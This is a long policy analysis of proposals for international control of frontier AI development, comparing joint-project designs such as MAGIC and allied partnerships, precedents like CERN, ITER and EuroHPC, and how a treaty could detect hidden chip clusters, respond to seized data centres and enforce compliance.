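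In 2015 the International Atomic Energy Agency negotiated an inspection of Parchin, an Iranian military site, to find out whether Iran had done nuclear weapons work there. To protect Iran's secrets, Iranian technicians took the samples themselves while the agency monitored the process. The agency's director general then visited the building. The samples contained a few particles of processed uranium, but Iran had extensively altered the site in the preceding years, and the agency could not fully settle what had happened there.

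Lighter checks would be easier to defend if they could still rule out the same violations. At a military site that only runs existing models, inspectors could count the chips, seal the racks and limit the speed of the connections between groups of chips. They could do all this without seeing the code or the military's requests to the models. That speed limit would not work for a supercomputer that simulates weapons, such as El Capitan, because it needs fast connections between thousands of chips. Its owner would have to allow stricter checks by mutually trusted equipment, replace the chips with ones that are slow at AI training, or ask the other members to trust its assurances.

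## One shared facility or several national ones, and who may use them

A regime that licenses several national sites has to persuade rival governments to let each other's inspectors in. A regime that permits only one site, which its members own and run together, could avoid much of this difficulty because each member would have staff there. The members would have to agree on who may work at the site and who gets the results.

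### MAGIC

The best-known plan for such a site is Hausenloy and colleagues' Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that can do most of the work people do. The consortium would be the only organisation in the world allowed to train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Member states would order cloud companies to block larger runs on their territory. Hausenloy and colleagues think this would need little new domestic monitoring because the companies already track large jobs. Later, members would set up a register of AI chips and restrict exports of chips and chip-making equipment to states that had not joined or had broken the rules.

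The consortium's staff would start with models at about the level of GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, and look for designs that are easier to understand and have known limits on their abilities. Once they had a provably safe model that matched existing ones, they would slowly move on to stronger models. If they could not prove a model safe, they would stop and wait for new evidence. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that there is little practical evidence for safer designs, so the consortium might stay at its first stage for years.

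The facility's computers would not be connected to the internet, and guards, cameras and biometric locks would control entry. Scientists would work in separate groups, and the consortium would check their backgrounds and monitor their private lives. They could be imprisoned for breaking their secrecy agreements, and could not take similar AI jobs after leaving. Singapore is one suggested location because it has technical expertise and good relations with the United States and China.

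The proposal cites the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that a large project can keep secrets. It is a poor example because, although the project stayed hidden from the American public, the physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies gave its secrets to the Soviet Union, as Belfield points out. Vetting would also be harder in a multinational laboratory. Many secure government sites hire only citizens and reject people with close relatives in hostile countries. A laboratory with American and Chinese staff could not apply such rules, since every employee would be a foreigner to most of the member countries.

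Hausenloy and colleagues imagine that the United States, China and a few other countries would start the project, with an early and credible promise that every other state may join. Members would share the benefits fairly. The first benefits would be scientific results from narrow systems, such as successors to AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. These results cost almost nothing to copy, so members would lose nothing by sharing them with another country. General-purpose systems would come later, and members would then also have to divide the profits.

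Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that wide membership conflicts with security, since each additional country that sends staff is another possible source of leaks. They would let many states take part in the moratorium but admit few people to the most advanced research, selected for expertise, security, lack of conflicts of interest and, as far as possible, a spread of nationalities. A state might therefore accept the moratorium and have none of its nationals in that research. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the economic benefits and added safety to be reason enough to join. That is plausible for a country with no AI industry, but less so for one with companies that would have to stop training large models.

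They concede other weaknesses too:

- One laboratory would probably make slower progress on safety than many groups trying different ideas. They would accept a network of fewer than ten laboratories, at some cost in security.
- The 10^24 limit would have to fall as training methods improve.
- A method that gets the same ability out of a smaller model may be good for safety, but anyone who applied it to a large model could get a much more capable one. The consortium would therefore have to vet its findings before sharing them, even with scientists from member states.

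The proposal does not cover how governments might agree to a moratorium. It also has no voting rule, budget or exit clause, so it is unclear whether the United States could overrule all the other members, or who would keep the model weights if a large member left.

### Other ways to own the machines

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, each country keeps control of its own chip clusters, subject to inspection, and operators keep their own model weights. MIRI explains that a state may leave but must spend twelve months helping to disable its clusters, and that the other states may still act against it if it later races to build superintelligence.

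Having several national facilities would change today's ownership the least, but many sites involve more than one country. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, lists a large site under construction in the United Arab Emirates, with the Emirati company G42 as the chips' owner and OpenAI as their user. At a site in Portugal, the British company Nscale owns the chips and Microsoft uses them. A licence would have to specify whether the host state, the owner's government or the user's government is responsible for a violation.

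**An allied partnership.** Belfield proposes a joint project of the United States, its democratic allies and the leading Western AI and chip companies. He would exclude China because he considers a joint American and Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable. His model is the F-35 fighter programme, which has three tiers of allies. An ally's tier reflects how much it pays and affects how much technology it receives and when it gets its aircraft.

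The partnership would agree to buy the next generation of AI chips before they went on sale, build a cluster in the United States under American security, and train one frontier model as a pilot. If the pilot went well, the partnership would repeat the process with each new generation and sell the old chips to companies and agencies in member states. Eventually chip makers might sell their newest chips only to the partnership, which would end private frontier training without an outright ban.

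Belfield considers voting by consensus, by simple majority and by size of contribution, but expects the United States to reject all three because it might be blocked or outvoted. It would instead consult its partners and then decide. Allies could object or withdraw, which Belfield thinks would give them some influence because the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea control parts of the chip supply chain. But he doubts they could carry out a rival project, since the East Asian allies depend on the United States for their defence.

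Past joint projects give junior partners reason to worry that they could be shut out despite contributing. Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, but the United States denied them the bomb afterwards. In 2019 it expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme for buying a Russian air defence system, although Turkish companies were making parts for the aircraft.

Belfield ranks the partnership against a private project and a purely national one on seven qualities. The partnership comes first on five, including safety and peacefulness, second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements. He bases the one for peacefulness on the idea that a government could hardly plan a surprise attack with AI while keeping its allies informed. This might reassure the Chinese government only slightly if the allies have no veto.

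**Shares and weighted votes.** A third model is Intelsat, the organisation that governments founded in 1964 to own a global communications satellite system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* argues that it is a better precedent than CERN or the Manhattan Project because people will use AGI mainly for commerce. The philosopher William MacAskill develops the idea in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). A small group of democracies would found the project and ban frontier training outside it. Members would vote in proportion to their ownership shares, and the United States would hold 52%.

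A fixed majority might be enough to bring Washington in, but it would leave the other founders in much the same position as Belfield's allies. Intelsat's history gives them some hope. Its American member began with 61% of the votes, but the permanent agreement of 1973 capped every member's share at 40%. By then other countries were using the satellites heavily and had more bargaining power. The other members of an AI project might gain little such power if all the chips and weights stayed in the United States.

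**A partnership of middle powers.** *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), written by about thirty experts and published by Oxford University's AI governance institute, addresses countries that have good researchers and some large computers but cannot keep up with the United States or China alone. It proposes that they pool chips, data and staff at a few core sites, fewer than the number of members. Otherwise, it argues, they must either depend on foreign models, which the supplier can restrict, or fall behind.

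Members could contribute money, computing time, data or people, and would receive licences to the resulting models, perhaps in proportion to their contributions. The founders would decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or release them openly. The blueprint calls for "agile" governance with independent management but, like MAGIC, does not say how members would vote or leave. Its purpose is quite different from MAGIC's. The project is meant to help its members reach the frontier and includes no plan to stop anyone else, so under a ban it would have to apply for a licence like any other project.

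**Common control of most chips.** The most far-reaching design would put most of the world's frontier computing power, for inference as well as training, under one international organisation. It is modelled on the European Coal and Steel Community of 1952, in which six countries put their coal and steel industries under a joint executive. The organisation would gather the chips at a few sites, run the most advanced models itself and record everything those models exchanged with the outside world. A minority of states, perhaps 30%, could halt its work by vote. States would regain computing power through quotas as the danger receded.

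A low threshold for stopping a project is attractive because no two large states could protect a dangerous one if everyone else wanted to stop it. But the Coal and Steel Community left mines and steelworks with their owners, and its two largest members, France and West Germany, had industries of comparable size. According to Epoch AI, the United States contained about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster capacity in May 2025, and China contained 15%. The United States would therefore be giving countries that own very few of the machines control over most of them.

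| Design | Who owns the chips | Who decides | Who holds the weights | Who may leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Presumably the consortium | Not specified | The consortium's vetted staff | Not specified |
| National sites under inspection | Owners in each country | United States and China, by consensus | Each operator | Any state, after twelve months of disabling its clusters |
| Allied partnership | The partnership, on American soil | United States, after consulting | The partnership, perhaps also licensed bodies in allied countries | Any ally |
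| Middle-power partnership | Members, with a few joint sites | For the founders to settle | For the founders to settle | Not specified |
| Common control | States or companies, under the organisation's control | A joint executive; a minority of states can halt it | The organisation | A state could go, but others could switch off its chips remotely |

### The records of CERN, ITER and EuroHPC

Advocates of a joint project often call it a "CERN for AI". CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, dates from 1954 and has 25 member states. Each has one vote in the council, which makes most decisions by simple majority, though members try to agree unanimously. Members pay roughly in proportion to national income. A member that gives notice can leave at the end of the following year. Spain left in 1969 and rejoined in 1983.

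CERN built each accelerator on the experience of the last, and in 2012 its physicists announced the discovery of the Higgs boson. Belfield recommends the same step-by-step investment for AI because members can see what one machine achieves before they pay for the next.

A shared AI project could not copy CERN's openness. CERN's founding convention forbids work for military purposes and requires the laboratory to publish its results or make them generally available. Armies have no use for particle measurements, and readers without an accelerator can do little with them, but publishing a better training method would help anyone with sixteen chips get around the cap. Even CERN has limited its openness for political reasons, ending its cooperation with institutes in Russia in November 2024 because of the war in Ukraine.

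ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in the south of France, is a closer match politically because its members include the United States, China and Russia, along with the European Union, India, Japan and South Korea. The European Union pays about 45% of the construction cost, and each of the others pays about 9%. Members contribute mostly by making reactor parts in their own factories, and each may use all the resulting technology. The most important council decisions need unanimity. A member other than the host could leave only after the agreement had been in force for ten years, and would still owe its full share of the construction cost.

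ITER's members have stayed together, and Russia went on delivering parts after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, but the engineering has gone badly. In 2006 the members expected to spend about €5 billion and start the reactor in 2016. Under the 2024 plan, research starts in 2034 and operation with the full fusion fuel in 2039. Estimates of the total cost usually exceed €20 billion, and nobody knows the exact figure because members need not disclose what their parts cost to make. In 2022 engineers had to stop work to repair sections of the reactor vessel that did not fit together accurately enough for welding.

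Some of this would not affect a computing project, which can buy thousands of identical chips from one supplier. But a project that needed seven governments to agree on every large step could not keep up with private companies. That slowness would make the Oxford blueprint unworkable, though it might suit MAGIC, where everyone else is under a cap and the staff are supposed to stop whenever they are unsure.

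EuroHPC, the European Union's joint supercomputer programme, is the only one of the three that shares computers. The Union pays up to half the cost of the programme's largest machines, and the host country and its partners pay the rest. The European Commission has half the votes on each purchase, and the states that help pay for the machine share the other half roughly in proportion to their contributions. The machines are open to users in the Union and in associated countries.

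The programme's newest large machine, Jupiter in Germany, has about 24,000 GPUs. EuroHPC chose the site in June 2022 and opened the machine in September 2025. American companies can build much larger data centres in less than two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

In October 2026 Canada agreed to join EuroHPC as part of a wider partnership with the European Commission (McLauchlan, 2026, *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*). This is a step towards the kind of partnership that the Oxford blueprint describes, and it will let Canadian researchers and start-ups use Jupiter and EuroHPC's other machines. Loupia (2026), in *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs*, adds that Europe and Canada together still do not come close to the giant American sites.

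### Dividing machine time and results

CERN and EuroHPC both grant access through scientific review. At CERN, physicists propose experiments, committees of other physicists review them, and the laboratory grants accelerator time to the best proposals. Applicants do not have to come from a member state. At EuroHPC, applicants explain what they want to compute and outside experts score the proposals. Successful applicants use the machines for free but must publish their results. EuroHPC's 2021 regulation restricts the machines to civilian work and limits paying commercial users to a fifth of the European Union's share of computing time.

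This kind of review would suit the South Korean protein model from the earlier sections. Its run needs about 280,000 chip-hours, and a shared site with 100,000 H100s has 876 million in a year. The whole machine could finish the run in under three hours, so there would be plenty of room for projects of that size. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, however, would occupy the same site for about 116 days, so at most three could take place each year. Ministers would take a close interest in who got those places, and a panel of scientists could hardly decide the matter alone.

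States that pay for a machine usually want a guaranteed share of it. LUMI, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Finland, gives half its time to applicants from all over Europe. The other half goes to the consortium countries that helped pay for it, in proportion to their contributions, and each country distributes its own share. Dividing time by contribution worldwide would give nearly all of it to rich states. Dividing it by population would give India about four times as much as the United States, which would be paying far more. A mixed system could guarantee every member a minimum, link a portion to payments and reserve some time for the best proposals from anywhere. EuroHPC shows that governments can accept something like this, at least when the machines are not a source of military power.

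Belfield describes two ways to give members access to a finished model. Members could send their questions to the central site and receive answers. Or the project could move the weights, under guard, to licensed companies or agencies in each member state, which would adapt the model and serve local users. Local copies would respond faster and make members less dependent on the host, but inspectors would have to watch every licensed body for copying of the weights and for further training that gave the model dangerous abilities.

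MAGIC could not offer remote use directly, because users in other countries cannot reach a machine with no internet connection. It would have to send an approved model to a second, connected site. A rule that all the weights stay in one building is therefore practical only while the building is used for research and not to serve users.

A middle course would keep any single government from taking the model. In the discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, one participant suggests dividing encrypted pieces of the weights among the founding members. The project could encrypt the weights and split the key so that, for example, any three of five members could restore it but two could not. This would protect stored copies, but the chips need the decrypted weights in memory while the model is running, and whoever controls the site might be able to extract them.

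Scientific results are the easiest benefit to share. Hausenloy and colleagues would check each one for danger before releasing it. A small group of specialists could check a new drug or a protein structure in a reasonable time. Software is harder to screen because it may contain hidden flaws, and general findings about AI would mostly have to stay inside the facility.

MIRI proposes using computing time to attract members to its coalition. Member states could use the coalition's clusters for beneficial applications, and poorer members would also get technical help and pay less towards monitoring. Non-members would receive no advanced chips and could face bans on selling AI services to members. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* instead proposes that non-members benefit too, so that they have less reason to steal the model weights or race to build AGI themselves.

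If outsiders receive everything that members do, they have little reason to accept inspectors. The project could sensibly share medicines and scientific results with everyone but reserve computing time for members. Membership would also have to offer enough to make states want to join. Under MIRI's cap, the coalition cannot offer better general models than those that already exist, so it can attract only states that are short of chips, which are unlikely to be the ones with the means to race.

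### The largest machines of 2026 and who could pay for one

The figures below for the American and Chinese sites come from Epoch AI, with those for the Chinese site taken from its *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Jupiter's GPUs count as one H100 each. The figures in the last column would apply if all the chips worked on a single run at half their theoretical speed.

| Machine | Owner | H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
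|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceX's AI business | 1,475,000 | 23 minutes |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 33 minutes |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 818,000 | 41 minutes |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 770,000 | 43 minutes |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 81,000 | 7 hours |
| Jupiter, Germany | EuroHPC | 24,000 | 23 hours |

These are estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) reports that a site's true power capacity differs from the estimate by more than a factor of 1.4 about one time in five. Errors of that size could change the order of the American sites, but the gap between them and Jupiter would remain very large. In late 2025, the Oxford blueprint put the combined tracked capacity of the G7 countries other than the United States at 79,000 H100-equivalents.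 Colossus 2 alone now has almost 19 times that capacity.

Private companies own nearly all of this capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A government that wanted to contribute a large machine to a joint project would have to buy it, rent it or take it from a company.

A copy of Colossus 2 might cost about $40 billion. This rough figure is based on Epoch's estimate of $35 billion for 1.1 gigawatts at New Carlisle, as reported by Tech Jack Solutions. That amount is more than twenty times CERN's annual budget. It is also about 1% of a year's economic output in Germany, Japan, Britain or France, so each could afford such a machine once. They could hardly afford to keep up, because the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.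 At that rate, the record would grow about 35-fold in the three years that EuroHPC needed for Jupiter.

Abecassis and colleagues argued that middle powers could manage this together. They projected that the leading cluster would cost $5.7 billion in 2026 and $20.6 billion in 2028. New Carlisle's estimated cost in May 2026 was already six times the projection for that year, though the projection leaves out buildings and power supply. The blueprint relies on more than €20 billion in European commitments, including five sites with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. Together they would probably still be smaller than the largest American site that year. The partnership would also need American chips, and therefore American export licences. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) sets a more modest goal, which is for such countries to preserve meaningful freedom of choice together.

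A small, rich state, rather than one of the traditional powers, could offer to host and pay for a shared facility. In June, Epoch AI expected the site in the United Arab Emirates to reach two million H100-equivalents by the start of 2028, more than any machine in the table. The other members would then depend on the host's goodwill, and on that of whichever larger country guaranteed its security.

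If everyone else had to stop at 10^24 FLOP, a joint project would need far less money because it would have no competitors to keep up with. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which Europe's Jupiter supercomputer could perform in 19 days. MAGIC could therefore begin its planned research on an existing machine, and a dozen middle-sized countries could run the project on a budget like CERN's. The main cost would fall on companies outside the facility. These companies are spending nearly a trillion dollars a year on AI infrastructure, according to Epoch AI, and much of that spending assumes they can train larger models, which the plan would forbid.

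## Seizure, hidden sites and enforcement

A supervised supercomputer stands on some country's territory, and that country can expel the inspectors even if it doesn't own the machine. In December 2002, North Korea broke the seals at its Yongbyon nuclear site and expelled the inspectors. It then restarted the reactor, and in October 2006 it tested a bomb. Other governments had almost four years to stop it and failed. They would have far less time if a host state seized a large AI data centre. A more patient violator could instead obey the rules at its declared sites and train its model at an undeclared one.

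### How long a seized machine would need

The breakout time is at least the size of the forbidden computation divided by the speed of the machine. A machine with 100,000 H100-equivalents can in theory perform 10^20 FLOP per second, but large training runs reach about 40% of that in practice, or 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second. At that speed, the machine would pass MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 7 hours and 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days.

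The leading data centres were that size in mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. The last row below is roughly the size of Colossus 2, the largest of 2026.

| H100-equivalents seized | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 9½ months |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 1,400,000 | 30 minutes | 2 days |

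The 100,000 chips could break the treaty in seven hours, but building something dangerous might take much longer, since MIRI deliberately set its limit below the size of runs behind models already in use. Matching the largest runs of 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would take the chips almost five months, and nobody knows whether that would be enough for a superintelligence. The violator would also need data, a tested program and engineers to deal with failures. A government that planned the seizure could prepare these in advance, and a site licensed to train models would already have them.

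Licensing a very large run creates another risk. If the host expels the inspectors when a permitted run of 10^26 FLOP is 90% complete, it will have the finished model three days later, with no inspectors left to test it. If it expels them after the run is finished, it can start using the model at once.

### Warning time and the size of sites

The other members have to agree on a response and carry it out before the machine finishes the forbidden run. If they need T seconds and the run takes F FLOP, the largest safe site has F / (4 × 10^14 × T) H100-equivalents. A response time of 30 days would allow a site of about 960 H100-equivalents under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, or 96,000 under 10^26. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having enough enriched uranium for one bomb. By that standard, the largest site could have about 80 H100-equivalents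 under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, or 7,900 under 10^26.

A site with 300 H100-equivalents could exceed MIRI's cap in about three months, and one with 100,000 could do it in hours. A higher cap would leave time to respond if a site of useful size were seized, but it would also let everyone train larger models.

Limiting the total number of chips in a country matters as much as limiting the size of each site, because a government that seized one data centre could seize the rest on the same day. A hundred sites with 1,000 chips each have the same total speed as one site with 100,000, although slow connections between them would reduce their output.

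### Watching the chips or destroying them

Destroying the chips would lengthen the breakout time to perhaps a decade or more, but MIRI would keep them to preserve existing AI services and give countries a reason to join. Scher and colleagues believe that states can track chips and verify their use, so they don't think the longer breakout time clearly justifies shutting off every chip.

That argument depends on other states acting in time, and several parts of the draft are meant to help them do so. Members would move their chips into a limited number of known sites, which are easier to watch and, if necessary, disable. The Executive Council could limit yearly chip production so that nobody could build up a stockpile and then withdraw. Operators would have to switch off any hardware whose use inspectors could not verify.

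Scher and colleagues also mention stronger measures. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's clusters, or build chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their permission. They could also place important machines in third countries, which could confiscate them if an owner left the agreement.

A kill switch is the only one of these that could reliably act within seven hours. But a host with physical control of the chips could try to remove it before the seizure, and each government would worry that its rival, or a hacker, might use it during an unrelated crisis. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, treat complete shutdown as a dependable last resort because an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from one point. Cutting the power works against a company that breaks the rules, but after a seizure the host government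 controls the switch.

One intermediate option is to reduce a country's chip stock, for example from 100,000 H100-equivalents to 10,000. Its breakout time to 10^26 FLOP would then rise from 29 days to more than nine months, and the remaining chips could still run a good deal of existing AI.

### Following the chips

To prevent hidden sites, Scher and Thiergart would mainly track chips rather than search for buildings. Fewer than 20 factories can make the necessary chips, while hundreds of data centres have enough power to house a dangerous cluster. A group of 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. A state could split 100,000 chips among 20 such sites and train one model across all of them. Scher and Thiergart think a determined government would gladly pay the difference if this raised the cost by 30%.

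New chips are easier to control than existing ones. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would track each new chip from the manufacture of its processor and memory to its installation at a declared site, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving a chip. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, since someone might otherwise repair it and use it elsewhere.

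Existing chips are harder to account for. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. From these figures, Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

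The AI Futures Project is more optimistic in Plan A, its proposal for a verified slowdown. It estimates that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Most of these chips are in giant data centres, and governments could trace the others through customer records. Rodriguez and Cox similarly estimate that about 99% of AI computing power is in large sites that states could declare.

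Even so, the missing 1.5% of 20.2 million chips would be about 300,000. If each were as fast as an H100 and they all worked together, they could perform 10^26 FLOP in under ten days. Scher and colleagues likewise argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. The forum discussion *Additional research for Plan A* mentions a figure of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, without allowing for detection, for a well-run Chinese effort to divert chips that starts a year before the deal.

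Plan A's second defence against a hidden project is that the declared projects would keep adding computing power, while the hidden one could not easily get more chips. Rodriguez and Cox conclude that the hidden project would fall behind. MIRI's cap lacks this defence because it stops the declared projects from advancing, so a hidden project with fewer chips could overtake them if it had enough time.

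### Looking for the building

Large data centres are hard to hide because they need so much power and cooling. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how analysts date the construction of a site from satellite images, then count its cooling units and fans to estimate how much power its computers use. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* also uses regulatory filings and data on chips, and estimates 237 megawatts and 199,000 H100-equivalents for one site in Nebraska. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of sites in Tennessee and the United Arab Emirates with company announcements and found the official construction dates unreliable.

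Smaller sites look increasingly like ordinary buildings. The descriptions below come from Koopmanschap and Barten, and the deadlines come from Scher and colleagues' plan for registering existing clusters.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Appearance from outside | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on such a small building | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket | Day 10 |
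| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Day 100 |

The treaty text gives members 120 days to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, but the plan allows two years to find those below 100.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that searched satellite images for data centres. It found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The result for large sites is encouraging, but the sample was small and the owners had presumably not tried to hide their buildings. If a state did try, Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders could not rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Intelligence agencies may do better than the published methods. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the records of companies that supply other specialised data centre equipment,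 but warn that an underwater site with good security might still escape notice.

Electricity records can reveal a site that satellites miss, because AI chips use a lot of power day and night, but cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and some factories have similar records. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) considers how a state might hide "islands" of chips inside large industrial plants such as refineries and steel mills. An island of 2,000 chips would draw 3.3 megawatts, which would be less than a fifth of the plant's own power use at fewer than a thousand sites. If the plant generated its own electricity, inspectors would have to compare the fuel it burned with the goods it produced. With islands of only 16 chips, a run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 130 host plants, and each plant would add staff who might reveal the secret.

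The study's goal is a 95% chance of finding at least one island within two years. If one of 1,000 plausible plants contained an island, inspectors who chose plants at random would have to visit 950 of them to reach that goal. If five did, about 450 visits would be enough. MIRI's draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. Over two years, 40 random visits would find a single island only 4% of the time, so inspectors would need good information about where to go.

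Some evidence of violations would have to come from people. Scher and colleagues would cancel secrecy agreements that prevent staff from reporting violations, and would offer asylum to informants and their families. They are less sure about cash rewards, which might look like paying citizens to betray their country. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also suggests monitoring payments for hiring and chip rental, and running sting operations in which agents pretend to be recruiting researchers or seeking chips for a secret project to see who agrees to help. It warns that AI research seems harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are its only inputs that leave much physical trace.

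A large staff does not guarantee that a secret project will be exposed. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, but Western governments learned its true scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, about fifteen years after a major expansion began.

### Proving that nothing is there

Inspectors can prove a violation by finding 10,000 undeclared chips, but they cannot prove that a country has no hidden site, however many empty buildings they search. The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same problem in early 1963, when they were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed on-site inspections. Moscow offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. Daley (2026) explains in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political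 judgements rather than scientific calculations. Each reflected how much uncertainty a government could accept, given that the inspectors might also be spies. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

An AI treaty could likewise ban only what outsiders can detect. But if that meant sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents, anyone could legally own an unmonitored cluster able to perform 10^24 FLOP in three days.

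Governments have both missed a secret nuclear programme in Iraq and wrongly believed that the country was hiding banned weapons. In the 1980s inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites and reported nothing wrong, while Iraq secretly worked on enriching uranium. Inspectors discovered the programme only after the Gulf War of 1991. In the months before the invasion of March 2003, inspectors made hundreds of visits and found no stockpiles of banned weapons. The American and British governments took this as a sign that Iraq was hiding them. After the invasion, their own investigators found none either.

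MIRI's challenge inspections would be faster than those under the chemical weapons treaty. The host would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, and officials could search people and vehicles leaving it in the meantime. That should be fast enough to catch a large cluster. Ten thousand H100s fill about 1,250 servers of roughly 130 kilograms each, so to hide them the host would have to remove more than 160 tonnes of equipment unnoticed.

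A more serious weakness is that each challenge inspection needs a consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the chemical weapons treaty, the accused state has no such veto. The draft partly compensates for this by having both countries run independent intelligence efforts, but an agency that located a suspicious building could not force the host country to allow an inspection.

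Daley argues that each additional detection measure reveals more secrets, while limits on what inspectors may see leave more doubt, which domestic opponents of an agreement can use to demand still more access. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might have to weigh the danger of a covert project against that of abandoning the agreement and racing to build superintelligence themselves.

### The ladder of responses

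The MIRI draft sets out steps for dealing with a suspected violation:

1. A member tells the suspected state about its concern. The state must acknowledge this within 36 hours and provide an explanation within five days.
2. If doubts remain, the Executive Council can gather documents, hold closed technical meetings or order a challenge inspection.
3. If it finds a violation, the council can demand extra monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions".
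4. Protective actions normally come after trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. They include cyberattacks on the project, the seizure of chips and military strikes on the hardware.

A state that takes a protective action must publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not use the action to take territory or overthrow a government. The other members promise not to retaliate against an action that follows these rules.

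The early steps suit a disputed record or a small hidden site, but they are too slow for a large seized machine. In the five days allowed for an explanation, 100,000 H100-equivalents would perform 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, almost as much as GPT-4's training took. Sanctions usually take months or years to work. The draft therefore lets members skip the milder measures in an emergency, and the seizure of a large site would almost certainly count as one.

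Consensus voting would also let China or the United States block a formal finding against itself, along with any sanctions the council might call for. But any member with "credible evidence" may take protective action on its own, and the council reviews the action only afterwards. On paper, either country would therefore find it easier to justify a cyberattack or an air strike on the other than to obtain a joint ruling.

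### Countries that stay out or leave

MIRI argues that a coalition can work without every country joining, as long as it controls the chips. By default, members would not sell AI chips or the machines that make them to outsiders. The chips outsiders already own would gradually wear out and become obsolete. Members would bar their citizens from funding, teaching or working on banned research anywhere in the world, and researchers who moved abroad to continue it would risk arrest. The coalition would also pay former AI developers to do safer research, which would make them more expensive for an outsider to hire.

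This should be effective against a country with few chips and no chip industry, but it would do less about gradual improvements in training methods. MIRI concedes that these could eventually cancel out the coalition's hardware advantage, though it thinks this would take a state with little computing power many years. Non-members could also undercut companies that have to pay for monitoring, and host research that members wanted to hide. MIRI therefore most wants countries that already have many advanced chips to join, and would use trade and access to technology to bring them in if possible, and sanctions if necessary.

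The chemical weapons treaty lets a member leave after 90 days' notice. Under MIRI's draft, a departing member would have to spend twelve months disabling its clusters, as described earlier, and would also have to hand over or disable its equipment for making advanced chips.

These terms would be hard to enforce against the countries that matter most. A government that leaves to pursue superintelligence has little reason to spend a year dismantling its data centres, and could complete a forbidden run within days of giving notice. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman similarly objects to Plan A that monitoring can show that a state has broken its promise, but gives the state no reason to keep it once its leaders, its technology or the balance of power have changed.

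MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world treats countries that pursue forbidden technology. Most of the world imposed severe sanctions on North Korea, and opponents of Iran's nuclear programme have repeatedly sabotaged it. Scher and colleagues also cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. They admit that sanctions did not stop North Korea. Its bombs did not end the world, but they think a single superintelligence might. An AI treaty with the same enforcement record would therefore have failed to achieve its purpose.

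### Could enforcement start a war?

Other treaties usually leave the possibility of force unstated. Scher and colleagues state it because they think a would-be violator is more likely to hold back if it knows what will happen, and because written rules may prevent abuse. They expect states could disable most data centres without much harm to people nearby, even though many are close to cities.

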